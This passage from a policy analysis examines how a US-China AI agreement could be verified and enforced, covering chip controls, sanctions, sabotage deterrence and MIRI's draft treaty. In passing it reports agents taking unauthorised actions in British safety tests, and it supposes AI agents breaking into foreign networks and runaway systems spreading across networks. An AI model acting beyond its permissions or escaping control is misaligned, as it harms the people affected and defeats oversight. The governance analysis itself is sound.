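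### Which obligations could be checked

Compliance with a duty to report AI incidents could be partly verified without counting chips. In April 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone about the accident. Similarly, an AI agent that broke into foreign networks would often leave traces there, and the victims could ask why they had received no warning, though they might not be able to prove where the agent came from. An incident contained within a Chinese or American laboratory would probably stay secret unless someone talked.

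Testing before release is easier to verify for many Chinese models than for American ones, because the Chinese companies publish the weights and American testers can download them and repeat the tests. If a company also gave the other side a digital fingerprint of the model when it was tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, the testers could confirm that the company had released the same model. Models whose weights stay private, whether American or Chinese, would need a secure testing arrangement like the British pilot.

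The tests themselves are a bigger problem. Dong notes that in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. So tests can find dangerous behaviour, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. A rule about releases also wouldn't cover a model that a company or an army kept for itself, but verification is possible for models on public sale.

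Violations of an agreement on military AI would be very hard to detect. A satellite can count drones but can't see whether an officer approved each target, and a software update could remove that approval step overnight. The model in a weapon may be small enough to run on the weapon itself, without the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues think inspectors could monitor. Either government could train its officers to keep a person in charge and invite the other to watch exercises, but neither could confirm what the other would do in a war. If Xi and Trump did agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions, each will have to rely mostly on the other's self-interest.

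Whether inspectors could verify a cap on training compute depends on its level and how soon it took effect. Today they could check a cap near 10^26 operations with some confidence, if they could enter every large data centre and intelligence agencies were looking for undeclared ones of 40 megawatts or more. But to rule out a violation by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to account for almost all of China's chips and almost all of America's much larger stock. A year from now, training a model of the same capability might take only 7 megawatts, and satellites would be much less help in finding the data centre.

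Inspectors would then need monitoring devices on the chips themselves, which Scher and Thiergart think would take two to five years to develop. Existing methods will therefore probably become inadequate before the better ones are ready. Washington and Beijing could shorten that gap by paying for the devices now, since neither would have to accept a cap to test them.

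## What could be done if China broke the agreement

If inspectors proved that China had completed a training run above an agreed cap, with its government's knowledge, the proof alone would do Beijing very little harm. To deter the run, the United States would have had to convince Beijing beforehand that the US response would leave China worse off than if it had complied.

### The same violation in three systems

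If China lost a trade case at the WTO and kept breaking the rules, the United States could raise tariffs, but this would take years and would not make up for past harm. WTO arbitrators set the penalty by estimating lost sales, and they would have no sensible way to put a dollar value on a forbidden AI model.

In a nuclear case, IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country. In Iran's case, more than four years passed between the exposure of a secret enrichment plant in August 2002 and the first sanctions in December 2006. China voted for those sanctions, but it could veto any against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. A case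 against China would be unlikely to reach the Council, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which sites to offer for inspection. The United States has the same veto and a similar voluntary inspection arrangement.

Washington and Moscow never let a third party rule on their arms treaties. They discussed complaints privately in a joint commission created in 1972, and a government that was still dissatisfied could match the violation or leave the treaty. In 1986 Ronald Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would no longer keep to the SALT II limits. That November it exceeded them by one bomber armed with cruise missiles. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, Washington stopped sending Moscow the data the treaty required. Matching a violation takes away the cheater's advantage if both sides can build the same thing at about the same speed.

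| System | Who rules | Penalty | How long it takes | Does it undo the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | A panel of experts, though an appeal now blocks its ruling | Higher tariffs | Usually three years or more | No |
| IAEA and Security Council | The IAEA board, then the Council | Sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Over four years for Iran | Sometimes, because a state can ship nuclear material abroad |
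| US-Soviet treaties | Each government for itself | Matching or withdrawal | Months to years | No, but the other side can catch up |
| AI agreement without a court | Each government for itself | Chip or mineral controls, or resumed development | Days to months | No, because copies of the model may survive |
| MIRI's draft AI agreement | The United States and China, by consensus | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or force | Five days for an explanation, with no deadline for a ruling | Partly, if the violator loses the chips that run the model |

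### What American chips are still worth as a threat

An obvious penalty would be to cut off China's supply of chips, which it would need to use a forbidden model widely. China could not quickly replace American technology if McGuire is right that it will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. But export controls would not affect the chips China already has, which ChinaTalk's analysts put at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, including rented ones.

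Washington has also used much of this penalty already. Under the rule of 16 November, suppliers need a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

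*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress estimate, made before the rule, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Losing access to all those chips would have been a severe penalty for breaking an AI treaty, but Washington can't threaten China with that loss while the rule is in force.

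The United States could regain leverage from the rule by approving some licences as part of an agreement and revoking them if China broke it. Data centres that already give Chinese companies this much access must obtain a licence to continue within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by about mid-February 2027, and officials will review each case. McGuire would object that granting licences helps China catch up in the meantime. But rented chips stay outside China, so the United States could cut off access to them much more easily than it could recover chips already sold.

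The H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence, offers less leverage. Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times. Beijing seems to have been the main reason. According to Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, partly because of guidance from Beijing.

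Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in one quarter, before it stopped shipping them in November. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If that number is right, Beijing was holding back chips equal to more than a fifth of China's estimated total. A threat to withhold H200s would probably not worry Beijing much.

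Chinese companies want American chips more than their government does. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others have ordered about 6 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth about $70 billion, and expect to receive only about 1% of them in the coming months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. These companies might press Beijing to keep an agreement that protected their supply, but Beijing has already overruled them once to help domestic chipmakers.

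The threat will also weaken as China makes more chips, and carrying it out speeds up that growth. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a leading Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after the November rule came out. Investors expected more demand for Chinese chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

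American chip companies could absorb the direct cost of tighter controls. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia expects other customers to make up the difference, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese retaliation through mineral restrictions could hurt many more American companies.

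That fear may already have affected enforcement. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, led to the November rule. If both accounts are right, relations with Beijing and a domestic controversy influenced when Washington acted.

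A threat deters cheating only if the target expects to escape the penalty by complying. China has little reason to expect that now, because the United States keeps tightening chip controls for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement.

### Lost benefits, resumed development and sanctions

An agreement could give its members benefits that a violator would lose. The Montreal Protocol, for example, bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with countries outside it. The benefits of an AI agreement might include warnings about dangerous systems, help with testing, chip licences and lower tariffs. The United States would put itself at risk by stopping the warnings, since a runaway system in Chinese networks could reach American ones. It could withdraw licences or tariff relief at less risk, so China would find those threats easier to believe.

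The most believable threat is that American developers would resume the work the agreement had stopped, because many of them would want to. They have far more chips than their Chinese rivals, so they could probably repeat a forbidden training run quickly. But both countries would then face the danger that had led them to agree. The threat also works only if Beijing prefers mutual restraint to a race, and it may not if it expects to catch up. For some violations, the threat makes no sense. If a Chinese company released a model that helped terrorists make a virus, releasing a similar American model would not make anyone safer.

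Sanctions would have to come from a coalition of governments, since China could block them at the UN. The most useful members would be Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines. Those companies would lose Chinese customers, and their countries would risk losing supplies of Chinese minerals. According to an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat, US senators have proposed compelling allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions, which suggests that these allies don't fully match them now.

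The coalition would also need the cooperation of countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The November rule names Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips might reach China. But Brazil and most of South-East Asia have joined the AI organisation that China founded, and they may not want to punish China. Narrow sanctions on chips and chipmaking equipment are plausible after a proven violation, especially if the allies had joined the agreement and seen the inspectors' evidence. A wide trade embargo is much less plausible, because most countries trade more with China than with the United States.

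### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a harsher deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming power. If every leading state knows this, each should be deterred from seeking such power.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States, defends the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja argue that frontier projects are easy to disrupt because large data centres are hard to hide underground and most developers have poor security. Governments would start with milder measures and escalate if a rival carried on. The clearest trigger would be AI systems that design their successors without human help. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on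 retaliation after an attack, because the sabotage itself stops the project.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protecting its data centres, and would push it towards less dangerous methods. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such a regime would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving, and that it could eventually end in escalation. It also accepts that sabotage could allow more time for safety research, and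 that an unrestrained race might escalate too.

Unlike the other remedies, sabotage can stop a training run before the cheater has a finished model. But the United States would have to find the data centre in time, which will get harder as forbidden runs get smaller. If it struck a site that also served ordinary customers, Chinese businesses and hospitals might lose services they relied on, and any retaliation would harm Americans.

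A secret cyberattack is a fairly believable threat, because governments have done similar things. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. A military strike on China is much less believable, because China could now retaliate with hundreds of nuclear weapons. Even in September 1964, when China was about to test its first bomb and could not yet retaliate with one, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites.

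### What MIRI's draft agreement provides

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the most detailed penalties of any AI proposal discussed here. A government with a complaint would send it to the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The complaint could then go to an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

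The procedure is much faster than the WTO's, but the council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. China or the United States could therefore block any finding against itself and any challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. However, no member has ever requested such an inspection.

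The draft's real enforcement comes from a different clause, which would let any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take protective action by itself, without a finding by the council. It would normally have to try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, and it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, helped write the draft, so at least one critic still thinks a treaty needs the threat of sabotage. But few governments would sign away the right to respond to an attack on their own territory, and China would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate while American missiles were hitting its data centres.

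Negotiators have got round a veto before. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. China voted for the resolution containing this arrangement, but when Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, China and Russia refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

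An AI agreement could apply the same idea to smaller penalties that each government controls. For example, the United States might suspend particular chip licences 30 days after a technical body reported a violation, unless both governments agreed otherwise. It would not need China's recognition to do that.

### If the United States broke the agreement

Most of these remedies would be weaker against an American violation, but China has already used export controls successfully against the United States. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths and battery materials that covered even some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1% of the value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025).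 Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures.

Beijing could make the same threat over an AI violation, and American officials would believe it. But Chinese mining companies would lose sales, and other countries would have more reason to develop their own supplies. At a summit with India, Australia and Japan on 17 November 2026, Trump was already promoting deals to reduce dependence on any single supplier of minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China's leverage from minerals will therefore shrink over time, as will American leverage from chips.

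Losing shared benefits would hurt the United States less, because China has less AI technology that Americans need. China would also struggle to match a forbidden American model. If an American developer secretly completed a training run of 10^27 operations, Huawei's site at Horinger would need almost a year to repeat it. Hendrycks and Khoja think security is poor at most developers, so China might prefer to steal the model. Theft would reduce the American advantage more directly than sanctions would.

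If the United States broke the agreement, few governments would join sanctions against it, and it could veto any at the UN. Chinese hackers could try to sabotage American data centres, but a military strike on them would be as dangerous for Beijing as a strike on Chinese data centres would be for Washington. American courts could punish a company that cheated if Congress had passed the necessary law, but they would be much less help if the president had secretly ordered the violation.

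Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for equal penalties. Scher and colleagues mention two options they left out of their draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its large chip clusters, or both could move important clusters to third countries that could seize them if a country withdrew. The switches would be dangerous in a war because each side would be tempted to use them first. Keeping chips in third countries looks safer, but neither army would want to depend on them.

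### Leaving, renewing and surviving a dispute over Taiwan

The notice period for withdrawing from an agreement can make cheating more or less tempting. MIRI's draft would require a year's notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A long notice period gives the other side time to prepare, but a government in a hurry might cheat rather than wait. McGuire says that AI models' capability doubles every four months, and at that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. For an agreement that caps training, about six months' notice might be a reasonable compromise, provided that inspectors stayed until the last day. That would be longer than a 100-day training run but short enough that a government might wait.

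The draft would also make a departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and would still allow other countries to sabotage its projects afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept such terms. If either did and later decided to leave, the other could hardly force it to surrender or disable its chips and equipment.

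Short terms would let both governments try an agreement without committing themselves for long. The trade truce works this way, and in September they extended its main terms by little more than two months. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* quotes the analyst Einar Tangen, who called that extension a "temporary sandbag". At each renewal the governments could correct mistakes, but either could also demand something unrelated. As the end of a term approached, both would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. A two-year agreement signed in early 2027 would also expire just as a new American president took office.

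MIRI's draft avoids this problem by having no end date but making the technical limits easy to change. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten a training cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Negotiators could use this arrangement to adjust the limits as algorithms improve, without reopening the whole treaty.

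Introducing obligations in stages would help more than short terms. The two governments could start with incident reports, then compare tests, register their chips and finally cap training. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement gradually. If China broke an early rule, Washington could refuse to go on to the next stage. This threat would be believable because carrying it out would do Americans little harm. Washington could also release some chip licences at each stage, so that China would have more to lose as the rules became harder to keep. But China's compliance in the early stages would not be strong evidence that it would keep the harder rules, and a slow schedule might delay the cap until hidden training runs were too small to find.

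Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, so a registry would need their records, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to a solution used in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

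China has broken off talks because of Taiwan before, and no wording can fully protect an agreement from a crisis over the island. Negotiators could reduce the risk by making incident reports and inspections legal duties, separate from political dialogue, and by giving the work to technical staff who don't need a minister's permission for each exchange. They could also agree that an unrelated dispute would not be grounds for either side to withdraw chip licences or minerals promised under the agreement. Cameras and sensors at data centres could keep sending data while diplomats weren't speaking, and if either government disconnected them, the other would know within hours.
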